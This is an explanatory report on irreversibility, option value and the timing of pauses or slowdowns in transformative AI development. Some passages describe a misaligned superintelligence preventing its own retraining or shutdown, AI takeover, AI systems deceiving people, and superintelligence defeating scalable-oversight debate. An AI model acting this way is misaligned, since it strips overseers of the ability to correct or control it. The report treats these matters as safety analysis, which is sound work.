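# Irreversibility and the Timing of Decisions about Transformative AI

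## What is being decided, and what irreversible means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The debate over its timing is about whether developers should build it as fast as they can, more slowly, or only after a halt. Much of that debate depends on whether people could reverse a decision to build such systems if it went badly, or a decision to wait if that turned out to be the mistake.

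### The systems in question

The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 by comparison with the industrial revolution. The term refers to effects on society, not to any likeness to a human mind. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) point out in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that separate AI services that together did most economically useful work could have effects of this size, even if no single service matched the full range of a person's abilities.

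Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of systems better at theoretical physics than the world's theoretical physicists and all their institutions. A superintelligence would almost certainly be transformative, but AI could be transformative without being superintelligent.

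Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. This is hard because an automated training process, not an engineer writing code, sets the billions or trillions of numerical weights that determine a modern system's behaviour. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) explains that nobody can then adjust those weights by hand to give the system a particular goal. Developers can retrain or switch off a weak system that turns out to be misaligned, but a misaligned superintelligence might be capable enough to prevent both.

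Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build more capable successors, each speeding up the next round. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* describes the full version as the point where systems can build their successors entirely by themselves, and warns that this might increase the risk of humans losing control. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. The interval between noticing a problem and being too late to fix it matters most for timing, and recursive self-improvement could make it very short.

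### A sequence of choices

Companies and governments will shape transformative AI through many separate decisions rather than a single vote. Companies decide how large a training run to start, how much of their own research to hand over to AI, and which systems to release. Governments decide what to permit, what to inspect, and whether to make binding agreements with other governments. In each case they can continue, slow down or pause, and after a pause somebody has to decide whether to resume. A company or country that slows down has to take into account that its competitors may not.

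Pacing means slowing the advance of AI capabilities without halting it. A pause means no longer improving the most capable systems, though existing ones may stay in use. Press reports often confuse the two. Reuters' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) described the heads of leading AI companies as calling for a pause, whereas *Against Coercion* (2026) interprets recent proposals from industry leaders as requests to slow the scaling of capabilities when safety testing falls behind, rather than freeze it.

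One example of what a pause might involve in practice is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about superintelligence. It would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using today's AI. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, since better ones would make models below the threshold more capable.

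This halt would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which may take decades. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for a similar halt in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts that the statement calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The better-known proposals for stopping are therefore conditional, and someone would have to judge whether the world had met the conditions. Resuming would also carry a danger, because computing power or methods that accumulate during a pause, which people in the field call an overhang, could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends.

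The question is under debate in December 2026 because the leading AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. In July, 1,386 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development worldwide, and rival leaders backed him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on ‘reckless’* (2026).

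### Three senses of irreversible

People use "irreversible" for at least three different situations, and in arguments about AI they slide between them without noticing.

Some changes are physically impossible to undo. If someone burns the only copy of a letter, no amount of money or goodwill brings back the words. Human extinction would be irreversible in this sense.

Other changes are possible to undo, but undoing them would be too disruptive or harmful. Mexico City stands on the soft bed of a drained lake and is slowly sinking, but moving some twenty million people to firmer ground is not a serious option. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of electricity. People could dismantle the grid, but doing so would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life.

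Other changes would be easy to undo if the right people agreed, but they will not. Wyoming and California each have two seats in the United States Senate, although California has more than sixty times the population. A different rule would be easy to write, but the Constitution protects each state's equal vote unless that state consents to lose it, and the small states have no reason to consent.

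It matters which sense a speaker has in mind, because the obstacles differ in how they might give way and in the precautions they call for. New technology can make an expensive reversal cheap, and political obstacles sometimes collapse in a week, as the Berlin Wall did, but physical obstacles remain. Someone who says that nobody could undo the release of a powerful AI system might mean that copies of it are on machines no one can find, that hospitals and banks would fail without it, or that no government would switch off its own system while a rival's was running.

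Arguments against a pause also involve different kinds of irreversibility. A pause is physically easy to lift, so the fear that it would become permanent must be about politics and institutions. But if a disease that better AI might have cured kills someone during the pause, that loss is physically irreversible.

Here, an irreversible step is one that nobody can undo within the time that matters without unacceptable sacrifice. This definition covers all three senses. Irreversibility also comes in degrees, since a step may take a year or a generation to undo, or may leave nobody to undo it.

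### Irreversibility as the mark of transformative technology

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone go further and make irreversibility part of what "transformative" means. They reviewed existing definitions of transformative AI and found them vague, for example about how large a change in wealth or power counts as "radical". So they looked in the history of technology for what electricity, nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution have in common, and concluded that it is practically irreversible change in the course of human life and progress.

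They borrow the core of the definition from Aviel Verbruggen. Under this definition, a change is irreversible if its effects last a long time, if nobody can undo it except perhaps at enormous expense, and if nothing could replace what it has created, damaged or destroyed. They add the word "practically" because nobody can be sure that a change is irreversible in theory. A change counts as practically irreversible once it has occurred and no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it.

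The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. Narrowly transformative AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI, in this classification, would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would be extreme enough to change the long-run trend in measures of human welfare, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Most writers use "transformative AI" to mean this radical level, and so does this report.

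The proposal helps identify what is at stake with AI well below superintelligence. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that mass surveillance built on existing AI could already change the powers of the state permanently. But if transformative AI is irreversible by definition, then calling it irreversible is no argument for delay. Someone who wants to wait has to show which step causes the irreversible change and how likely that change is to be bad.

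Their radical level includes AI that reverses trends people had thought practically irreversible. That seems right, and it means that whether a trend counts as practically irreversible always depends on the tools people have at the time.

### Steps, lock-in and points of no return

An irreversible step is an action, while lock-in is a state in which an outcome persists because changing it has become impossible or very difficult. Lock-in can happen without any irreversible step. The usual example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878 and now commonly thought to be a poor arrangement of the keys. No single purchase of a typewriter was irreversible, and anyone can now switch layouts on a computer in seconds. But typists still learn QWERTY because keyboards have it, and manufacturers keep building it because that is the layout typists know.

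A point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer prevent an outcome, and it may come well before the outcome itself. Before each take-off, airline pilots calculate the speed above which they can no longer stop on the remaining runway. Past that speed, they have to take off even if an engine fails. With AI, the equivalent might be the day a government comes to depend on systems it cannot withdraw, years before the harm occurs.

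Pilots have a number to watch for, but nobody has one for AI, and the moment when a change becomes irreversible may be hard to recognise even afterwards. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a totalitarian regime that has just taken over the world with the help of AI and looks highly likely to last. An observer at the time could not know for certain that the takeover was permanent. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also think a sudden technical advance could have radical effects with no milder ones beforehand to warn people.

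### Permanent harm and permanent good

Irreversibility is not bad in itself. Vaccination ended the spread of smallpox, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Eradication could physically be undone, since two laboratories still hold the virus, but its value depends on its being permanent. A health official who delayed eradication to keep options open would have made a terrible mistake.

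People's greatest worry about AI is irreversible loss on the largest scale. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) counts human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia as existential catastrophes. The loss must be permanent, so a new dark age that lasted centuries and then ended would not count, however terrible it was for those who lived through it. Ord argues that societies usually learn to handle dangers by trial and error, but that here they would need foresight because there are no second chances.

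How bad the loss would be depends partly on one's ethics. On a view that values the total welfare of everyone who would ever live, early extinction is enormously bad because it prevents nearly all of those lives. The person-affecting view counts effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, and gives no weight to bringing new people into existence. Greaves notes that this view's implications for extinction are less clear. It would still count the deaths of people now alive, whether AI or a delay in medical progress caused them.

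Greaves also discusses the opposite of an existential catastrophe, an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested calling this an "existential eucatastrophe". One example might be the creation of a superintelligence that did what people wanted and permanently ended the threat of extinction. If AI development leads to such an event, its irreversibility is a reason to want it.

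### The asymmetry claim and four positions

The argument for waiting is that people who hold off on building superintelligence can still build it if they later conclude that it would be safe, whereas if they build it and then conclude that they should not have, there is probably no going back. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, calls this an "enormous asymmetric benefit in waiting versus rushing", because almost everyone would still enjoy the rewards of a later and safer start. He grants that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive and considers this a real drawback. In economists' terms, waiting has option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open when people may learn more before they have to make it. The argument assumes both that building is irreversible and that not building is reversible, and a person can accept one assumption without the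 other.

Those who would wait accept both halves. They expect to learn by waiting, gaining information and safety methods without anyone building more capable systems. Those who would proceed reply that delay also causes permanent losses, beginning with the deaths of people whom faster progress would have saved.

Others would continue but keep the ability to stop. They put more trust in learning by doing, meaning the information that comes only from building or deploying more capable systems. They also want working means of restraint in place before there is evidence that they are needed, which *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls "building the brakes". The remaining position is to stop looking for one decisive step, on the view that lock-in builds up gradually through many acts of reliance that each looked easy to reverse at the time.

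## How irreversibility gives value to waiting

The idea that waiting has value because it keeps a choice open comes from economists who were thinking about forests in the early 1970s. They worked out why a planner who expects to learn more should hesitate to do something irreversible today. Their result holds only under certain conditions, and much of the disagreement over AI is about whether AI development meets them.

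### Forests and a ring road

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether authorities should keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, when they do not yet know how much people will value the forest in future. If they keep the forest, they can still log it later should timber turn out to matter more, but they cannot bring it back after logging if wilderness turns out to matter more. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authorities should count the lost options against logging, and that it is worth giving up some immediate benefit to wait for the missing information.

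Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, looked at a similar choice over a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain benefit with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Economists call this result the irreversibility effect. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts used averages in this way.

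In a laboratory experiment, Rauchs and Willinger (1996, *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*) found strong support for Henry's prediction that people take less irreversible positions when they expect more information.

### The formula and a worked example

Fisher sets out the problem in two periods. In the first, a planner either permanently develops a piece of land or leaves it alone. Before the second period, the planner learns some fact, θ, that determines how valuable development is. If the land is still undeveloped, the planner can choose again.

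Write B₁ for the benefit in the first period and B₂ for the benefit in the second, with 1 for developed land and 0 for undeveloped land. E stands for the average over everything θ might turn out to be, weighted by probability. Developing at once is worth

B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

and holding off is worth

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

where "max" means the larger of the two values in the braces. The planner gets the larger one because the choice comes after the discovery. A planner who held off but learned nothing would have to choose by averages, and would get only

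B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to a planner who holds off:

quasi-option value = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

Quasi-option value can never be negative, because a planner can always ignore what they learn. Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" because economists were already using "option value" for a different idea that depends on people's dislike of risk.

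For a version of the land example with AI, suppose that a developer can build a superintelligence today, which yields 100 if the system is safe and minus 200 if it is dangerous. The numbers are only for illustration, and the units are arbitrary. The probability that the system is safe is 0.8, so building today has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. Never building yields 0, so a developer who had to make a final decision today would build.

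But suppose the developer can also wait one period, which shrinks all values by a tenth. A safe system then yields 90 and a dangerous one minus 180. If the developer learns nothing by waiting, waiting is worth 36, which is 4 less than building now. If the developer learns for certain whether the system is dangerous, it builds the system only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 = 72, and the quasi-option value is 72 − 36 = 36.

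Even an optimist might have reason to wait on these terms. If the probability of danger were only 0.05, building today would be worth 85, while waiting for full information would be worth 85.5.

### Investment as an option

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Fisher describes their basic case, in which a firm is deciding whether to build a widget factory. Once the firm builds the factory, it cannot recover the cost. The price of widgets will rise or fall next year and then stay where it is. Under the standard rule, the firm should build if it expects to earn more than the factory costs. But it could wait a year, see the price, and build only if the factory would be profitable.

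Dixit and Pindyck compare the firm's position to owning a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Building uses up the option, so losing it is one of the costs of building. In the AI example, the developer who waits holds an option worth 72. Building today is therefore the right choice only if it is worth more than 72, not just more than zero.

Writers can give two different figures for quasi-option value in the same problem. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, defines the term as the value of waiting minus the value of the best choice someone could commit to today, which gives 72 − 40 = 32. Arrow and Fisher's formula gives 36. Fisher argued that their approach was formally equivalent to Dixit and Pindyck's, but Traeger (2014) showed that the two measure different things. The 36 is the value of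 the information to a developer who is waiting anyway. Subtracting the 4 lost by delaying leaves 32, which is the figure that matters for deciding whether to wait.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, showed that a firm should invest only when deferring would cost more than the expected value of the information it would gain. Suppose each period of waiting has an even chance of exposing a danger that nobody has yet noticed. Waiting one period before building is then worth 54, two periods 56.7 and three periods 54.7. The developer should build after two periods without a warning, because the remaining danger is too small to justify another delay.

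Option value therefore supports a pause only while people are learning enough from it. It does not support a permanent ban, which would give up the option. The OECD makes the same point about forests, where waiting is always better than committing to permanent preservation as long as development might turn out to be worth more. Someone who wants superintelligence banned permanently needs a different argument, such as that no evidence could make it acceptable.

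### Changing one assumption at a time

Waiting may not reveal every danger. Let d be the probability that waiting reveals a danger if one exists, and assume there are no false alarms. A developer who gets no warning goes ahead, and sometimes builds a dangerous system. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × (1 − d) × 180 = 36 + 36d. This is more than 40 when d exceeds about 0.11, so a one-in-eight chance of catching a real danger would be enough to justify waiting.

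That threshold is low because waiting shrinks all values by only 10 per cent in the example. If it shrank them by 30 per cent, d would have to exceed 0.43. People who think each year of delay loses a great deal of value can thus agree with everyone else about the danger and still need much better evidence that they would learn something from a pause before supporting one.

Waiting could also give researchers time to make a dangerous system safe. If they succeeded in half of such cases, fully informed waiting would be worth 81 instead of 72.

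A pause might also never end. Let q be the probability that it becomes permanent, and assume that a future without superintelligence is neutral, with a value of 0. Fully informed waiting is then worth 72 × (1 − q), which is better than building today only if q is below 0.44. If a permanent pause would instead be as bad as success would be good, with a value of minus 100, waiting is better only if q is below 0.19.

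Finally, building may be easier to reverse than in the example. Let r be the probability that people can correct a bad outcome, so that they lose 20 instead of 200. Building today is then worth 40 + 36r. Waiting for full information is still worth 72, because a developer who knows about the danger avoids even the smaller loss. Building today is therefore better only if r exceeds about 0.89. If r is 0.8, building today is worth 68.8, which is still less than waiting.

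The thresholds also depend on each other. The table shows that q and r matter more when we learn less by waiting. Each of the last two columns changes only q or only r, and correction works equally well on a system built later.

| Probability that waiting reveals a real danger (d) | Value of waiting if q and r are 0 | Waiting is better while q is below | Waiting is better while r is below |
|---|---|---|---|
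| 1.00 | 72 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 63 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 54 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 45 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

If a pause would reveal only a quarter of real dangers, a one-in-eight chance that the pause becomes permanent is enough to make building today the better choice. Nobody has reliable values for these probabilities for AI. But the example helps identify the source of a disagreement, since two people who give the same probability of disaster may still disagree about whether a pause would end or whether a mistake could be fixed.

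### What the argument requires

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, quotes Fisher's conditions for option value: people are uncertain about the costs and benefits, they can expect to learn more over time, and at least one of the alternatives is irreversible. Option value also requires that people be able to act on what they learn. Any of these four conditions can fail.

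Waiting has value only if the developer is uncertain whether the system is safe. A developer who knew it was safe would lose 10 by waiting, and one who knew it was dangerous would never build it.

Waiting has value only if time reduces the uncertainty. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance. The information also has to arrive without anyone taking the irreversible step. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* studies the opposite case, in which only an irreversible commitment produces new information, and finds that the irreversibility effect can disappear. His example is the release of genetically modified organisms. In the AI example, if developers could find out whether a superintelligence was dangerous only by building it, waiting would be worth 36 and building today 40.

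Small experiments may offer an alternative to both committing and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models firms that can adopt AI, wait, or run a limited pilot that they can abandon. In this model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of the abilities the firm builds through it exceeds the pilot's cost. In the AI example, a pilot that took one period and fully revealed the danger would be better than building today at any cost below 32. However, people would have to be able to really abandon the pilot, and a firm trying out an office assistant can be much surer of that than a laboratory testing a system more capable than its staff.

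People also have to be able to act on what they learn. A warning is no help if the developer will build anyway, perhaps because investors insist or because a rival is about to take the option away. The same formula applies if d is the probability that waiting reveals a real danger and the developer then holds back. Suppose that waiting reveals half of all dangers but developers heed only one warning in five. Then d is 0.1, just below the threshold at which waiting is worthwhile. Tewari cites a related caution from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that a series of decisions is not a real option unless its holder has a credible right to act, a limited loss and a meaningful decision still to make.

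Lastly, one choice has to be easier to reverse than the other. If people could always correct a bad outcome after building, at a loss of 20, building today would be worth 76, more than waiting for full information.

### When learning does not favour caution

The argument so far concerns a yes-or-no choice, but many decisions about AI are matters of degree. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some conclusions about option value change when developers can choose how much to develop. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) had already shown that expecting to learn more does not always make people more cautious.

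Epstein compares people who are equally uncertain today but expect to learn different amounts before their next decision. If the choice is all or nothing, expecting to learn more can only strengthen the case for waiting, because someone who waits can use later information, while someone who commits has nothing left to decide. Epstein gets a similar result for a planner who can pave farmland to make highways but cannot turn highways back into farms. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land they should pave now.

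Epstein gets a different result for saving. A person divides a fixed sum between spending in three periods, and will learn something about the return on investments before the second. Spending is irreversible, so expecting to learn more gives the person a reason to save more and have more money to invest when the news comes. But better information also improves the person's prospects, which reduces the need to save. Which effect is larger depends on the person's coefficient of risk aversion. Expecting to learn more makes the person save more if the coefficient is below 1, spend more today if it is above 1, and do neither if it is exactly 1.

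Epstein finds the same ambiguity for a firm that must order machines now and can hire workers later, after learning something about the price of its product. If workers can easily do the machines' job, the prospect of learning leads the firm to order fewer machines. If they cannot, the firm may order more, because workers hired later would be of little use without machines.

The same thing could happen in AI. A company that expects safety research to improve quickly might start a larger training run today, trusting that it will know how to handle the problems by the time they become serious. Expecting to learn more would then make the company bolder, even though the run might be hard to undo.

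Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that the exceptions are rarer than Epstein's paper suggests. They define the irreversibility effect as a move towards whichever choice leaves the most flexibility, which need not be the smallest investment. They argue that under this definition the effect holds for Epstein's firm too. They accept two kinds of real exception but consider them special and probably unimportant in practice.

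Their definition is useful for thinking about the pace of AI development. The slowest rate of progress does not automatically leave people the most choice later. If a halt led to a large overhang, for example, a moderate pace might give governments more time to respond at each step. The case for waiting is clearest for a single step that nobody could reverse.

### Irreversible costs on both sides

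Sunstein, a legal scholar, accepts that it can be worth giving something up to avoid an irreversible harm when the alternative is reversible, but he objects that the alternative is often irreversible too. Because time runs in one direction, every decision is irreversible in some sense. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, for example, will never get the afternoon back. An irreversible loss also has to be serious to justify special precautions, and some permanent losses, such as losing a wisdom tooth, are too minor.

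Sunstein's main example is climate change. The judge Richard Posner had argued that cutting emissions early is like buying an option, because it lets people stop or slow global warming later at a lower cost. Sunstein agrees but adds that cutting emissions can also have irreversible effects. Companies that invest in cleaner equipment cannot get their money back, and a country that gives up coal may turn to nuclear power, which could cause irreversible harm. He writes that people are often dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". In an earlier article, Sunstein argued that trying to take precautions against everything would rule out every option, including inaction, because even inaction carries risks.

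He still sees a place for precaution. On climate change, he thinks the likely damage from warming justifies the irreversible costs of cutting emissions. He asks people to compare the size and likelihood of the permanent losses on each side. In the AI example, suppose waiting also causes a permanent loss, on top of the tenth that all values lose. If waiting fully reveals the danger, it is still better than building today as long as this extra loss is below 32. If waiting reveals only half of all dangers, the extra loss has to be below 14.

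The comparison requires a common scale, which some people would reject. Sunstein describes a second meaning of irreversible harm, in which the loss is unlike anything that might compensate for it. People who mourn the extinction of a species do not mean that they have lost a valuable option. Someone might likewise refuse to count human extinction as minus 200, or the deaths of patients during a pause as a reduction of one tenth. That person could accept that waiting brings information but still deny that the sums are enough to decide what to do.

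Option value does not always make much difference in practice. The OECD found only a handful of studies that measure it. One, on tropical forests in Costa Rica, concluded that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but that this mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary values of forest right. But another study asked 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, and the cost they attached to committing at once, instead of learning more for another year, was over 75 per cent of what they would pay for cleaner water. If AI is more like the Costa Rican forests, the basic estimates of danger and benefit matter more than any premium for keeping options open.

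### The same argument against regulation

The premium goes to whichever choice is easier to reverse, which is not necessarily a pause. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the theory to argue against passing AI laws early. He thinks people worry too much that government is falling behind the technology. He argues that regulators hold a "regulatory real option", meaning they can act now or wait to use their authority until they understand what needs regulating.

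Rinehart thinks existing rules would still govern AI during the wait. He counts more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level, and notes that the authorities can also protect consumers and recall products. In the AI example, this means he expects existing law to correct many mistakes.

His argument depends on laws being hard to undo. He doesn't argue for this directly, though he stresses the value of flexibility. If a legislature could repeal a bad law as easily as it passed it, it would lose little by trying a law. The assumption is reasonable, because companies spend money on complying with a law, officials build careers on enforcing it, and those who benefit from it will resist repeal. Legislators can reduce the problem by including an expiry date, so that the law lapses unless they renew it.

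Even so, a law that is hard to repeal is easier to reverse than human extinction. Rinehart says that for existential risks, detection is more important than prevention. That can be right only if detection comes before the irreversible step and leaves enough time to act. If regulators first learned of the danger from a system they could no longer control, they would have waited too long to use their authority.

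Rinehart therefore argues for delaying legislation in the same way that others argue for delaying superintelligence. Legislators cannot simply follow both pieces of advice, because while they wait to learn more, developers may keep building.

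## The case that building is irreversible and pausing is not

People who want to wait think that not building is plainly the choice that is easier to reverse. Their argument has four premises:

1. Once a system that outclasses humans is acting at scale, people cannot reliably correct it or withdraw it.
2. People who do not build such a system today can still build it tomorrow.
3. Time can bring knowledge or safer methods.
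4. Delay has a bounded cost, while the loss from a failed attempt has no such bound.

They conclude that developers should wait. A person can accept this without thinking disaster likely. In the worked example above, waiting for full information was slightly better even when the risk of disaster was one in twenty.

### What the premises claim

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, explained what he meant by an AI takeover (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano sees a high risk of this within three years. He thinks many people might well die, but a takeover could be irreversible even if nobody did, because people would have lost the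 means to undo it.

The premise that building remains physically possible after a pause is hard to dispute. A company that halts a training run still has its chips, data and engineers, and could start again the next morning.

During a pause, people would keep the AI they already have. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that today's models would bring enormous growth even if nobody trained new ones. He thinks people are still learning how to use them and would keep getting better at it for ten years or more. He admits that stronger models would do more, do it better and probably do it more cheaply, but he would give up those gains for time to work on safety.

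The possible loss from building is everyone alive and, for those who count future people, nearly everyone who would ever have lived. If that loss were literally unbounded, no test short of certainty could justify building, and the argument for waiting would become an argument for never building. People who want only a pause therefore have to treat the loss as enormous but finite. The larger they make it, the stricter their test for resuming has to be. Suppose that a dangerous system in the worked example causes a loss of 4,000 instead of 200, and that a pause reveals nine in ten real dangers. A developer who waited, and then built if no warning came, would on average gain nothing.

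### Only one attempt

The best-known defence of the premise that nobody could correct a superintelligence is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that alignment has to work on the first system able to defeat its makers, because methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on that one, and nobody could then try again.

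*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, divides AI development at the moment when AI systems become able to kill everyone if they prefer to. Until then, developers can run a test, watch it fail and retrain the system, but afterwards a failure is final. Developers therefore have to test systems that have no realistic chance of taking over, and rely on the results for systems that do.

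Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. As a precaution, someone might first make him the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. Good behaviour there would be poor evidence of what he would do with an army, because the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider several ways around the problem. Researchers might learn to read an AI system's internal states well enough to predict what it would do with a real opportunity to take over. But the prediction would depend on a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, which nobody could test in advance. Researchers might instead trick a weaker system into believing it could take over, for example with fake weapons, and train it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system foolish enough to believe the trick would be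 different from the later system that can recognise real weapons. Developers might also build several superintelligences to police each other, but this too would have to work the first time.

Even a large body of evidence could mislead people. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that aliens offered Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery, and threatened destruction for failing, at a time when physicists knew only Newton's mechanics. The theory had succeeded in a thousand areas, and a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was one of the few signs of trouble. But the theory breaks down at the speeds such a journey would need. To prevent disaster, a regulator would have had to refuse permission because of that discrepancy. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a real regulator would do so, which is part of why they want humanity to back away from superintelligence entirely.

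Yudkowsky thinks the problem is solvable. In an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin*, he suggested that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He thinks the knowledge is attainable but nobody has it yet, as the premise about time requires.

Developers could build in a way to fix mistakes later, such as an off switch or a system trained to accept correction. This would help with many errors, but not with an error that disables the repair mechanism itself. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA spacecraft that landed on Mars in the 1970s. The engineers knew they could never repair it in person, so they designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to look after its ageing battery, and the new code accidentally overwrote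 the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, and NASA never regained contact.

The same essay quotes researchers who think talk of a single attempt is misleading. Christiano expects people to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks points out that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that developers might catch AI systems attempting to take over, and learn from that.

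Carlsmith also notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing. They do so by practising in safer situations that are similar enough to the real one. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, for example, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about fifteen kilometres of the moon's surface. Carlsmith thinks the core of the worry about AI is that no such rehearsal may be available.

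Yudkowsky and Soares are right that if development continues, some system will probably be the first that could defeat its makers, and that nobody can repeat that first trial. It is less clear how much that system would differ from the one before it. If developers took small steps and studied each system for a long time, they would probably face fewer surprises than if recursive self-improvement produced several generations in a few months. But small steps might not be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares care most about the change in what the system has the opportunity to do, and a slight gain in ability could give it an opportunity that no earlier system had.

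### Evidence that arrives too late

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. He chose the figure to show that some of the most basic disputes about AI safety are still open, and does not claim that it is precise. He does not expect anyone to resolve these disputes until it is too late to change course. He thinks that people's actions in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and that they should pause now despite the uncertainty.

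The argument from option value fails if decisive evidence comes only after someone has built a superintelligence. A pause can help only if it improves either the theory or the tests people can run on weaker systems.

In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), former British defence secretary Des Browne recalls that some scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not test this without risking the disaster itself, so they settled the question by calculation, found the reaction extraordinarily unlikely, and went ahead. Browne argues that AI scientists have no comparable calculation showing that disaster is so unlikely, and that many of them are warning of the opposite.

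Irving told 80,000 Hours that he doubts results from today's systems will carry over to more capable ones. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model trained to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When his team also trained it to write poetry, its answers stayed polite, but it readily wrote horrible racist poems. He grants that more capable models may generalise better, but he thinks AI companies rely on this too much, since all their data comes from systems less capable than the ones that worry him.

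Some tests can nevertheless reveal a problem early. Many companies plan to use AI systems to help supervise AI systems that are smarter than people, an approach known as scalable oversight. In one version, two systems debate and a human judges. While Irving was at OpenAI, his colleague Beth Barnes tested this with human debaters, who argued about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a complicated false argument in which neither debater could find the mistake. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a mistake would point to it.

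Irving expects that a superintelligence could defeat most forms of scalable oversight in the same way, and nobody has a good solution. But Barnes found the problem in experiments that used no AI system. Her results show that researchers can learn something important by waiting, although finding a danger has so far been easier than removing it.

Irving's new organisation, Resolution, is trying to get more results like this from mathematics and small experiments. He says AI companies do hardly any theory because experiments have worked so well for them. He also thinks AI could speed up theoretical work, since a computer can check whether a proof is correct. At present nobody can prove that scalable oversight would work reliably, even in a simplified model.

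A pause could help even without a discovery. Irving thinks the training methods that keep a superintelligence aligned may be slower and more expensive than those that do not. In an all-out race, companies would struggle to use a method that was, say, two to ten times slower, but they could use it if they agreed to slow down.

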